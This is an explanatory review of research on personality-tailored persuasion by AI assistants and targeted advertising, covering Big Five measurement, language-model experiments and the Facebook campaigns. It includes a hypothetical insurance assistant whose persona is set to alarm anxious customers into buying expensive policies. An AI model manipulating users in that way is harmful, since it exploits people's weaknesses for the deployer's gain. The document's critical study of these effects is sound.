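# Personality-adaptive AI assistants and the manipulation of individual users

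## What a personality-adaptive assistant is

A personality-adaptive assistant is an AI assistant that changes its manner or apparent character to suit each user. It might chat freely with an outgoing user and keep its answers short for a reserved one. The idea is slightly older than ChatGPT. In *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care*, Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2022) proposed software that would infer people's traits from their language and adjust its own personality to suit them. They criticized the therapy chatbots of the day, such as Woebot and Wysa, for having one fixed personality for all users. Building an adaptive chatbot was a research project then, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can now do much of this from a few written instructions.

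Two parties decide how such an assistant behaves. The provider trains the model and sets the terms on which others may use it. The deployer offers the model to users and chooses its persona, the character it presents in conversation. A single company can be both. The worry is that a deployer who can guess a user's personality could choose a persona to manipulate that user. Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, though philosophers define it in different ways.

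### The Big Five

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, the Big Five. Openness is curiosity and a taste for ideas and art. Conscientiousness covers order and reliability, extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy, and agreeableness covers compassion and trust. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety and sadness. Each trait is a continuous scale and most people score near the middle, so "an extravert" is shorthand for someone in the upper half of the extraversion scale.

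The scores come from questionnaires. Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* introduced a standard one, which has sixty short statements, twelve for each trait. People mark each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One extraversion statement completes "I am someone who…" with "Is outgoing, sociable". Another, "Tends to be quiet", indicates low extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging all twelve. Someone who marks 4 for outgoing and 2 for quiet therefore contributes two 4s to the average. Half the statements for each trait are reversed in this way, so a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the scale.

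Soto and John renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis. A high scorer is just someone who agrees with "Worries a lot" and disagrees with "Is relaxed, handles stress well".

Researchers who are short of time use shorter forms. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* offers versions with thirty and fifteen statements but recommends the full one where possible, because it is more reliable. In the experiments on tailoring, a less reliable measure of personality makes any effect of personality look smaller than it is.

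### Three kinds of tailoring

People use the term "personalised persuasion" for three different practices. Each has its own evidence, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

Message matching means tailoring the content or style of a message to the recipient's traits. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked the language model GPT-3 to write one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts preferred the advertisement written for them. Participants in such experiments read a text but don't interact with an assistant that has a personality. Researchers often measure perceived persuasiveness, or how persuasive people say a message is, which can differ from whether it changed their opinion or behaviour.

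Arguing from facts about the reader needs no theory of personality at all. A model that knows a user's age, job or politics can pick the arguments most relevant to that person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate GPT-4 with and without access to such data about them. After the *Author Correction* (2026) to that article, the experiment no longer establishes that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive than it was without them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage for political messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader over its untailored ones, although both kinds persuaded people. (Microtargeting is choosing or writing messages for narrow groups or single people from data about them.)

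Persona matching gives the assistant traits chosen to suit the user. These may be similar to the user's own traits or complementary. A quiet user could get a quiet assistant, or a talkative one that keeps the conversation going. The evidence on whether matching helps is mixed. *Vibe Check* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which people liked a computer more when its personality matched theirs, and another in which giving a text-based health assistant the user's Big Five profile brought no significant benefit. The most direct large test is *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), in which 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with an extraverted or an introverted chatbot. It found no gain in persuasion when the chatbot's personality matched the user's.

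The distinction between message and messenger predates chatbots. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) separates matching an appeal's content to the recipient from matching its source or setting, and discusses cases in which matching backfired. A commercial assistant can change its wording, arguments and persona within one reply. If sales then rise, the sales figures alone will not show which change was responsible, so the controlled experiments are worthwhile.

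### Ordinary benefits

Most reasons to adapt an assistant are harmless. One user wants the short answer first, another wants every step, and a frightened patient may take in nothing until they are calmer. *The Personalization of Conversational Agents in Health Care* cites work in which adaptive systems improved users' comprehension, satisfaction and task efficiency, and made behaviour change more likely. Few people object to an assistant that gets patients to take their medicine, but the same influence causes concern when it is used to get people to buy something. Ahmad and colleagues hoped that adaptive agents could support people who are waiting for a therapist. The psychologists and psychiatrists who evaluated their design found it promising, though this is expert opinion rather than a measured benefit to patients.

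The evidence about work is firmer. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, paired 1,258 people with AI agents randomly prompted to be high or low on each Big Five trait. Each pair had forty minutes to make display advertisements for a think tank, and separate raters judged the results. Conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious agent. Extraverted people made worse advertisements with a conscientious agent, by 0.39 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The three largest effects were all losses like this, so the experiment is better evidence that a bad pairing hurts than that a good one helps much.

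In the three worst pairings in that experiment, the agent pushed back on its human partner slightly less and took direction slightly more, which suggests that an agreeable manner can be bad for the user. Although the agent's persona changed what people produced, pairing had no reliable effect on their own ratings of the teamwork, at least none that a sample of this size could detect.

### Four steps, and an insurance example

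Matz and colleagues describe two jobs in personalised persuasion: identifying a person's psychological profile and crafting a message that fits it. Software had already automated the profiling, from things like Facebook Likes and card spending, while the writing still needed people. A deployer who wants to influence users through an assistant's manner has a slightly longer list:

1. Infer the user's traits.
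2. Choose a manner for a user with those traits.
3. Make the model adopt that manner.
4. Measure whether the user does what the deployer wants.

Suppose a company sells travel insurance through an assistant on its website. A customer who is flying to Thailand for two weeks asks what happens if she falls ill there. Then she asks whether she will have to pay the hospital up front. Finally, she asks what happens if she falls ill on the plane, although the assistant has already answered that question.

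The model estimates from these messages that she scores high on neuroticism. This may well be wrong, because three questions about illness are little evidence, and a calm person with a heart condition might ask the same ones. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* describes the accuracy of such estimates from text as modest, with better results from extended conversations such as interviews.

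The company then has to choose the assistant's manner. A calming assistant could explain what the basic policy pays for, mention that her bank account may already include some cover, and tell her that she can decide tomorrow. An alarming one could open with the price of an emergency flight home, return to that price whenever she hesitates, and recommend the most expensive policy. Everything both assistants say could be true, and the calming one is not necessarily more honest, since it could steer her past an exclusion that she ought to read.

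It is not obvious whether a calm assistant or an alarming one "matches" an anxious person. Matz and colleagues left neuroticism out of their iPhone experiment for a related reason. They argued that a message for emotionally stable people would appeal to people at both ends of the scale. An anxious customer may like the calm assistant better and still buy more from the alarming one. The company has no established rule to follow and would have to try both.

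Making the model adopt the manner is the easy part. The company writes it into the system prompt, the deployer's instructions to the model, which the user usually does not see. Ju and Aral got their effects with a single line of personality prompting. Eder and colleagues used a longer prompt and checked it by having the model fill in the Big Five questionnaire. On the five-point extraversion scale, the model averaged 5.00 under the extravert prompt and 1.27 under the introvert one. Other methods set a trait by changing the model's internal activity directly.

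Finally, the company checks its records to see whether the customer bought a policy and which one. It can't tell from these whether she needed the policy, and it has no commercial reason to find out. Sales are still a better measure of the assistant's influence than her own rating of how persuasive it was. Eder and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their opinion more after talking to one that disagreed with them.

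A company that measures sales well might not even need psychology. It could vary the assistant's manner at random, record who buys, and use with each customer whatever worked on people who write similarly. The assistant might end up frightening anxious people even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

### How to read the effect sizes

One standard measure of the strength of such effects is the correlation, written r, which shows how closely two things go together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) call an r of 0.05 very small, 0.10 small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large. They suspect that most psychological findings of 0.40 or more are overestimates. For comparison, they put the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose at 0.11 and the correlation between height and weight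 among American adults at 0.44.

To express r as a number of buyers, suppose the insurance assistant uses each of its two manners with a different group of 100 customers, and half of all 200 buy a policy. The more successful group then has 50 + 50r buyers. An r of 0.30 means 65 buyers in that group and 35 in the other, and an r of 0.10 means 55 and 45.

A standardised difference, written d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By the conventional rules of thumb listed in CEBMa's *Effect Sizes*, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, customers who met an alarming assistant might spend more than those who met a calming one, with d = 0.2. If spending followed a bell curve, the average customer in the first group would then spend more than about 58% of the second group. With groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 is about the same as an r of 0.10.

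Studies that use the full range of personality scores often report a standardised coefficient (β). In the iPhone experiment, β for extraversion was 0.40, meaning that people one standard deviation higher in extraversion leaned, on average, 0.40 of a standard deviation further towards the extravert's advertisement. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was wide (0.16 to 0.63) because only 120 people took part. When Matz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 471 people, they got a lower but more trustworthy estimate of 0.29, with a narrower interval of 0.18 to 0.39.

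Some results are given as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 50% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to only 60%.

Eder and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2), so an experiment with a hundred people may miss one. Errors in the four steps also shrink effects. Suppose that choosing an assistant's manner by customers' true neuroticism scores had an effect of 0.20, and that the model's estimates correlated 0.40 with the true scores. Choosing by the estimates would then have an effect of roughly 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08.

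That is tiny for any one customer, but it may not be for the insurer. Funder and Ozer point out that a very small effect can matter when it reaches millions of people or affects the same person repeatedly, provided that it is real and people don't get used to it. If r is 0.05, 100,000 customers use each version of the assistant, and half of all 200,000 customers buy a policy, the more successful version would sell 5,000 more policies than the other.

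## Facebook advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence that message matching changes what people do comes from Facebook. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three real advertising campaigns and counted clicks, purchases and app installs. Their abstract reports "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases" when an advertisement suited its audience's extraversion or openness. The figure for purchases comes from a beauty retailer's campaign, and the figure for clicks comes from a crossword app's. Together the campaigns reached about 3.7 million people, most of them through the beauty retailer.

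### Guessing personality from Likes

Facebook let advertisers target people who had liked a particular page, but not people with a particular personality. Between 2007 and 2012, a Facebook app called myPersonality had offered users personality tests, and many of them also gave it access to their profiles. Matz and colleagues used these records to calculate the average extraversion of users who liked a given page, such as Lady Gaga's. They kept pages whose fans were close to average on the other four traits. For the beauty campaign, they chose from the pages Facebook offered to advertisers the eight with the most extraverted fans, including "Making People Laugh", and the eight with the most introverted fans, including "Stargate".

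A single Like is weak evidence of someone's personality. Fans of the extravert pages averaged 0.54 of a standard deviation above the mean in extraversion, and fans of the introvert pages averaged only 0.20 below it. If extraversion among the introvert-page fans follows a bell curve with the usual spread, about 42% of them were more extraverted than average. Facebook's tools at the time could not restrict an audience to people with two or more of the chosen Likes, so the researchers could not make their targeting more accurate. They argue that their results are therefore conservative because better profiling should produce larger effects, but this follows only if personality caused the effects.

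More Likes allow a better guess at someone's personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, cite an estimate that a model with 300 of someone's Likes can predict their personality better than their spouse can. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because a spouse's judgement is not a very demanding standard. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, reviewed 41 studies and concluded that digital footprints (the traces people leave online) predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between the guess and the questionnaire score. The accuracy a study reported depended mostly on how rigorous its methods were, and much less on the type of model or data.

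### The beauty retailer

Professional designers made five advertisements for introverts and five for extraverts. Pacific Standard's *How We Give Online Advertisers the Tools to Manipulate Us* quotes some of the slogans, including "Beauty doesn't have to shout" for introverts and "Love the spotlight and feel the moment" for extraverts. The campaign ran for seven days and showed both sets to both audiences, who were all women in the UK aged 18 to 40.

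| Audience | Advertisements | Women reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert | Introvert | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introvert | Extravert | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extravert | Extravert | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extravert | Introvert | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |

The two matched groups made 238 purchases, or 15.1 per 100,000 women, while the two mismatched groups made 152, or 9.8 per 100,000. The matched rate is 54% higher, which is where "up to 50%" comes from. But at the mismatched rate, the matched groups would have made 154 purchases, so the gain was about 84 sales among nearly 1.6 million women, or one for every 19,000 who saw a matching advertisement.

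The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.002, but this measure is somewhat unfair because the correlation is bound to be tiny when almost nobody buys. The retailer would care more about the advertising cost per sale, which was about £8 in the matched groups and £12.70 in the mismatched ones. The whole campaign cost less than £4,000, but an advertiser with a large budget would gladly take a saving of that size on each sale.

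The gain was also larger for introverts, who bought almost twice as often after seeing the introvert advertisements as after seeing the extravert ones. Extraverts bought 26% more often after seeing the extravert advertisements, but with so few purchases, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The 54% figure compares matching with deliberate mismatching, which no retailer would do. A retailer without psychological data would pick the better set of advertisements and show it to everyone. Here that was the introvert set, which produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women across both audiences. Matching produced 15.1, about 11% more, and all of that improvement came from the extraverts, where the evidence is weakest.

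### A crossword app and a puzzle game

The second campaign promoted a crossword app to Americans whose Likes suggested high or low openness. Matz and colleagues told the two groups apart by Likes for pages such as "Philosophy" and "Farm Town". The campaign used one advertisement designed for curious, unconventional people and another for people with traditional tastes. It reached 84,176 people, of whom 1,130 clicked and 500 installed the app. When the advertisement matched the audience, the odds of a click were 38% higher and the odds of an install 31% higher.

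All of the gain in installs came from people low in openness. Of those who saw the traditional advertisement, 0.96% installed the app, against 0.41% of those who saw the unconventional one. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after seeing the unconventional advertisement, which was written for them, than after seeing the traditional one (0.48% against 0.54%), though chance could easily explain the difference. The traditional advertisement therefore did at least as well with both audiences, and the company could have got slightly more installs by showing it to everyone than by matching.

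The third campaign compared two advertisements for a puzzle game, both aimed at American women aged 35 and over who liked similar games. Fans of those games tended to be introverted. The company's usual text began "Ready? FIRE!" and the new one began "Phew! Hard day?" The new text raised the odds of a click by 30% and of an install by 15%. (The article's text gives 3,173 clicks for this campaign, but the two groups in its table add up to 3,367, and the reported rates fit the table.)

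There was no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new text might have been the better advertisement for anybody. Matz and colleagues report a further analysis that counts against this, but a comparison with extraverts would have been more convincing.

### Clicks, sales and Facebook's delivery system

In the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, Byron Sharp, a professor of marketing science, points out that only about one woman in 300 clicked on the beauty advertisements, a rate the institute puts below the Facebook average. Introverts who saw the extravert advertisements clicked at the highest rate.

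Sharp is right about the clicks. Matching made no difference to them in the beauty campaign, where the matched and mismatched groups both clicked 33 times per 10,000. But a low click rate is a poor argument against the effect on sales, because the campaign made a profit in all four groups. Sharp also warns that a narrowly targeted campaign can show high returns because it reaches people who were likely to buy anyway. This is a good reason to distrust an advertiser's own figures, but it cannot explain why one audience responded differently to two sets of advertisements.

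The matched groups made 4.6 purchases for every 100 clicks, and the mismatched groups made 3.0. Matching seems to have had its effect after the women arrived at the shop, which is puzzling because an advertisement should have most of its influence before that. The mismatched advertisements may have attracted people who were curious but had no wish to buy, or the women who saw them may have been different to begin with.

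Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the second possibility in 2018. In a proper experiment, researchers randomly assign the advertisement each person sees, so the groups differ only by chance. On Facebook, the advertiser sets the audience, but the platform's delivery system picks which members see each advertisement. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the system finds a different mix of users for each advertisement, so a difference in sales may come from the people or from the wording. Researchers cannot easily correct for this afterwards. UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, reports that even the engineers who build these algorithms cannot fully explain why a given person saw a given advertisement.

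If students on the introvert list clicked on the extravert advertisements, the system might show those advertisements to more students, who have less money to spend on make-up. Clicks would then rise and sales would fall, even if the wording changed no woman's decision to buy. The introverts who saw the extravert advertisements did click the most and buy the least.

The viewing figures also point to uneven delivery. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people in the low-openness audience saw the matching advertisement and only 8,926 saw the other. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, took such imbalances as a sign that people had not been randomly assigned to advertisements. They left the three campaigns out of their meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) partly for this reason and partly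 because studies with millions of people would have outweighed the others.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general but thought them unlikely to explain this pattern. The results give them some support, because each set of advertisements sold better to its own audience, even after an adjustment for age. If the delivery system had merely found better customers for the introvert advertisements, those advertisements would have sold more in both audiences. To produce the observed pattern, it would have had to find better customers for the introvert set in one audience and worse ones in the other, which is possible but requires more of a coincidence.

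The beauty campaign is reasonable evidence that different advertisements sell better to people with different Likes. It is much weaker evidence that personality was the reason, or that the same woman would have acted differently after seeing the other advertisement. Fans of "Stargate" and fans of "Making People Laugh" probably differ in many ways that a personality test does not measure. A company that varies its own assistant's manner at random avoids the delivery problem.

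### What other experiments found

The idea of matching advertisements to the Big Five personality traits came from laboratory research. In 2012 Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen tailored a message about a mobile phone to people's personality profiles. Matz and colleagues report that people liked the phone more, and were more willing to buy it, when the message suited them. Matz and colleagues ran their Facebook campaigns because such laboratory studies were mostly small and relied on questionnaires.

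Many laboratory experiments have tested message matching in general. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants and found an average effect of r = 0.20, with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.22. They studied "motivational" matching, which fits a message to people's goals, needs or values. For example, a message might stress independence to readers from individualistic cultures, or networking to volunteers who want to meet people.

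Only some of the experiments behind this average concerned personality. Many matched messages to the situation, for instance by first putting people in a particular frame of mind. Matching to lasting characteristics of the person had a smaller effect, of 0.15 to 0.17. Those characteristics included cultural values, political leanings and self-monitoring (how far people adjust their behaviour to fit in), and the analysis has no separate figure for the Big Five. It also excluded experiments that used the full range of trait scores, such as the iPhone experiment.

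Matched messages also had a larger advantage over messages that went against people's motives (0.30) than over generic ones (0.17). *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) later reported two experiments with American adults in which a mismatched message reduced persuasion. This effect may partly explain why the introverts whom the beauty retailer told to love the spotlight bought the least of the four groups, by a clear margin. The retailer may have lost more sales by mismatching than it gained by matching.

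Journals tend to favour positive results, which can inflate an average like this one. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues tested for this publication bias in several ways. For example, they compared journal articles with unpublished dissertations and found no overall difference. But among experiments that crossed two messages with two kinds of people, the design also used in the beauty and crossword campaigns, they found a suspicious number of results that only just reached statistical significance. Overall, they thought that bias had little effect.

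The spread of results is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the technique. For most outcomes, the probable range for a new experiment's result ran from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50, so a company trying matching for the first time could well find that it backfires. About two-thirds of the experiments used students, and the benefits faded over time.

In *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) pooled 53 experiments on personalised advertisements of all kinds. Randhawa reports, in *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, that personalisation made the advertisements slightly more effective and that there was no evidence of publication bias.

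Perla and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their meta-analysis addresses the question most directly because it covers the whole procedure, from guessing someone's personality online to sending the tailored message. They found that messages tailored to personality had a negligible effect on behaviour. Once they allowed for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of the two steps was close to zero.

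These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. If the 0.17 advantage over a generic message is accurate, but the advertiser has to guess people's traits with an accuracy of 0.22, the effect shrinks to roughly 0.17 × 0.22, or 0.04. With two groups of 100 customers, half of whom buy overall, that means 52 buyers in the group shown the matched message and 48 in the group shown the generic one. Only a very large experiment could distinguish this difference from no effect.

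### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made psychological targeting notorious. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience in 2016 that the company had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Carrella and colleagues repeat reports that the company secretly collected data from over 50 million Facebook users and targeted voters in the Brexit referendum. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, searched the company's offices, examined its records, and concluded in 2020 that it had not been involved in the referendum campaign, apart from some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. The regulator produced no evidence that the company's advertisements had changed anyone's vote, but it was investigating the misuse of personal data, not measuring persuasion. It did find internal messages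 in which staff doubted that the company's predictions were as accurate as the company implied in its sales pitch.

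## Messages written by language models for a reader's personality

Professional designers made the beauty retailer's ten advertisements. A language model can write a different one for every customer at almost no cost, and several teams have tested whether people find such messages more persuasive. Many of their experiments used GPT-3 or the first versions of ChatGPT, which are early models by 2026 standards.

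### Seven experiments with GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The widest-ranging tests are the seven experiments that Matz and colleagues published in 2024, which include the iPhone advertisements. They had 1,788 participants in total, although the last 297 had taken part in an earlier experiment.

The researchers gave GPT-3 very short prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Besides the extravert and introvert advertisements, GPT-3 wrote pairs for people high and low in openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The researchers took the adjectives from a standard personality test but softened a few unflattering ones, so the advertisement for disagreeable people addressed someone competitive rather than quarrelsome.

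Participants compared the two advertisements in each pair on an 11-point scale with one advertisement at each end, so people who love iPhones couldn't simply give every advertisement high marks. But personality can affect the answers even when everyone prefers the same advertisement. If 11 means a strong preference for the extravert version and 6 means no preference, averages of 9 for extraverts and 7 for introverts would count as a matching effect.

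The table gives the standardised coefficient (β) for each trait in the two iPhone experiments and in a third that advertised Nike sneakers.

| Trait | iPhone, 120 people | iPhone, 471 people | Sneakers, 192 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

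Extraversion and openness had an effect in every experiment, though the effects were smaller after the first. Agreeableness had no effect in any of them. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may respond to persuasive messages of any kind, and note that none of the advertisements mentioned altruism or harmony, which agreeable people tend to care about. In the second experiment, telling some participants about the AI or the tailoring made no detectable difference.

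The third experiment also tested traits outside the Big Five. ChatGPT wrote messages about exercise for people who mainly pursue gains and for people who mainly avoid losses, but matching the message to the reader had no significant effect. Matching its climate action appeals to readers' moral values made them more effective when the appeals stressed loyalty, fairness or authority, but not when they stressed purity or care.

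### What people said they would pay

The later experiments measured how much people said they would pay, without requiring them to spend any money. In one, 192 people saw four iPhone advertisements in turn and said how much they would pay for the phone, up to $1,000. For the extravert advertisement, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion offered $33 more. The equivalent difference for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant.

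People who see several advertisements can compare them, which customers rarely do. In a preregistered experiment, Matz and colleagues therefore showed another 320 people one version each, either the extravert or the introvert one. People still rated the advertisement as more effective when it matched their personality (β = 0.25). The effect on what they would pay was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.27, so the experiment can't rule out either no effect or one as large as before. Similarly, climate speeches matched to readers' politics raised hypothetical donations by about $2 when people read all five speeches, but produced no detectable gain when each person read one.

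The last experiment came closest to what a company would do. Matz and colleagues already had participants' personality test results from six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for sneakers, aimed at whichever of three traits was that person's furthest from average. Matz and colleagues targeted a single trait because ChatGPT, when given a full profile, had written one sentence for each trait.

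People who first saw a tailored advertisement for Rome would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one, with an interval of roughly $5 to $230. When the same people rated both advertisements, the difference was $58. For the sneakers, the corresponding differences were about $5 and $2, and neither was significant.

Matz and colleagues think a trip may be easier to personalise than a pair of shoes. That may be right, but the prompts also differed, because ChatGPT received the name of the trait for the trip to Rome and a description such as "disorganized and careless" for the sneakers.

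A bigger problem is that nobody rated an advertisement written for someone with a different personality. The generic advertisement for Rome offered history, landmarks and luxury accommodation, while one tailored advertisement promised nightlife until sunrise and another promised a weekend without schedules. The tailored advertisements may simply be livelier, and people of any personality might pay more after reading them.

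Matz and colleagues tested 33 effects across their seven experiments. Thirty were in the expected direction and 20 were significant, while chance alone would produce about two significant effects. Personality clearly affects which of these messages people prefer, but there is much weaker evidence that a matching message makes them willing to pay more.

### Advertisements for anxious readers

Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism, so their results don't help the travel insurer much. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that included it. GPT-3.5, another early model, wrote two one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone, one aimed at open people and one at neurotic people. The researchers added two human-written advertisements for the same traits and showed each of the four to 100 Americans.

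Open people who saw GPT-3.5's advertisement for open people rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for less open people who saw the same advertisement. GPT-3.5's advertisement for neurotic people produced no such gain. Neurotic people who saw it rated their intention to buy at 3.77 and calmer people at 4.15, a difference that could be due to chance. The human-written advertisement for neurotic people had a similar result.

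These figures compare different people reading the same words. Open people may be keener on a new phone whatever the advertisement says, and anxious people may be more cautious about buying one. The experiment doesn't support the idea that a model can sell more to anxious people just by writing for them.

Meguellati and colleagues then had newer models, including GPT-5, write phone advertisements that were not tailored to personality. These used general techniques, such as citing experts or stressing popularity, and AI-generated images. Of 800 people, 59% preferred the AI advertisement to a human-made one that used the same technique. A company might sell more phones with one good advertisement for everybody than with advertisements tailored to personality.

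### Political advertisements and the figure of 2,490

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied political advertisements and a single trait, openness. They began with ten real Facebook advertisements that had run in the UK. A language model scored how much each text should appeal to open readers, and participants took a twelve-item openness test. The matching score is the distance between the two, after converting both to standard deviations from the average:

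matching score = |z(reader's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

A higher score, despite its name, means a worse match. For example, if a reader is 1.0 standard deviation above average in openness and an advertisement is 0.5 below, the score is |1.0 − (−0.5)| = 1.5. If a model rewrites the advertisement to be 0.8 above average, the score falls to 0.2.

People rated each advertisement's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. With the real advertisements, ratings fell by 0.07 for each unit of mismatch in a sample of 440 people and by 0.08 in a sample of about 800. But these advertisements had different subjects, so open readers may have agreed with the causes in the "open" advertisements, whatever their style.

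In a fairer test of style, Simchon and colleagues gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT a short definition of openness and had them rewrite each advertisement twice, once for readers high in openness and once for readers low in it. They tested each model's versions on about 800 people. For each unit of mismatch between the reader's openness and the advertisement's, ratings fell by 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and by 0.01 for GPT-3's. The GPT-3 result just missed statistical significance. GPT-3 had barely followed the instruction, since its two sets of versions differed by only 0.07 of a standard deviation in their openness scores, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's. The experiments also used only the ten pairs from each model that differed most, so a campaign that used every rewrite would probably have a smaller effect.

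Simchon and colleagues call their effects "rather small" but argue that they add up. In a simulation of 100,000 responses, going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people, and going from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more. These numbers sound alarming because elections can be decided by fractions of a percentage point.

The simulation's results depend on what "persuaded" means. It counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passed 3, the midpoint of the scale, so someone who moved from 2.99 to 3.01 would count. None of the experiments measured whether anyone changed their opinion or their vote. A perfect match also requires the campaign to know every voter's openness exactly and to have an advertisement at just that level. The simulation doesn't include a rival campaign doing the same.

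The estimate also looks closer to the effect of the real advertisements than to the effect of ChatGPT's advertisements. If ratings form a bell curve around the midpoint with a standard deviation of one point, raising every rating by 0.07 points moves about 2,800 people in 100,000 past the midpoint, while raising every rating by 0.03 points moves about 1,200.

### When the topic matters more than the reader

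Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, investigated why tailoring works in some cases and fails in others. Their three experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and had 618 participants in China, mostly young and nearly all with degrees. Participants compared pairs of messages on the same kind of two-ended scale that Matz and colleagues used.

In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote messages promoting smartwatches and flu vaccination to people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching the message to the reader's personality worked in only one of the four combinations, the vaccine message tailored to conscientiousness. Xu and colleagues then read the messages and noticed that they differed in content as well as style. The smartwatch advertisement for open people described the watch as "a timepiece of art" and included little about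 its functions. The one for less open people mentioned health data, calls and payments, and participants on average preferred it.

For the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention health monitoring, calls and mobile payment in every smartwatch advertisement. They call this "semantic anchoring": fixing the main facts about a product so that only the style varies. Nearly all the comparisons now showed a matching effect, with d between 0.32 and 0.45. Anchoring could plausibly explain the improvement, but the two experiments used different people, and the researchers also asked GPT-4 for less flashy language in the second. A firmer test would randomly assign people to anchored or unanchored messages.

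The third experiment used anchored messages on five more topics and found matching effects in 16 of 18 comparisons. Matching messages to agreeableness had failed for phones and sneakers, but it improved at least one of the three ratings for a disaster relief appeal. That fits the suggestion that matching works on agreeable people only when the message is about something they care about.

The topic often mattered more than the reader's personality. On average, participants preferred the extravert version of an advertisement for a music festival, the agreeable version of the disaster appeal and the open version of an advertisement for photography workshops. Xu and colleagues call these shared expectations "topic stereotypes". Bottled water had no such stereotype, and participants did not clearly favour either version of its advertisements.

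The average participant's preference for the extravert version of the festival message was at least 0.65 of a standard deviation from neutral. The largest matching effect for any topic was a gap of 0.68 between the two halves of the sample, which would put the introverted half about 0.34 below the average. Introverts therefore probably preferred the extravert version too, though less strongly. The organisers could send it to everyone without knowing anybody's personality, whereas tailoring might be worthwhile for bottled water.

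### Do ratings show persuasion?

Most of these results concern perceived persuasiveness. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, point out that neither Matz and colleagues nor Simchon and colleagues directly measured changes in attitude. Their own experiment did measure these changes and found no advantage for tailored political messages. But it tailored the messages using demographic and political facts about readers, so it doesn't settle whether tailoring to personality makes messages more persuasive.

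Simchon and colleagues defend the ratings, arguing that clicks may be a good measure for products but a political advertisement is meant to win support for an idea. They cite a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* offers further support from messages meant to frighten people. In two data sets of about 200 people each, the results fitted the idea that judging a message effective leads to persuasion better than they fitted the reverse. But the data come from a single point in time, so they can't show directly which came first.

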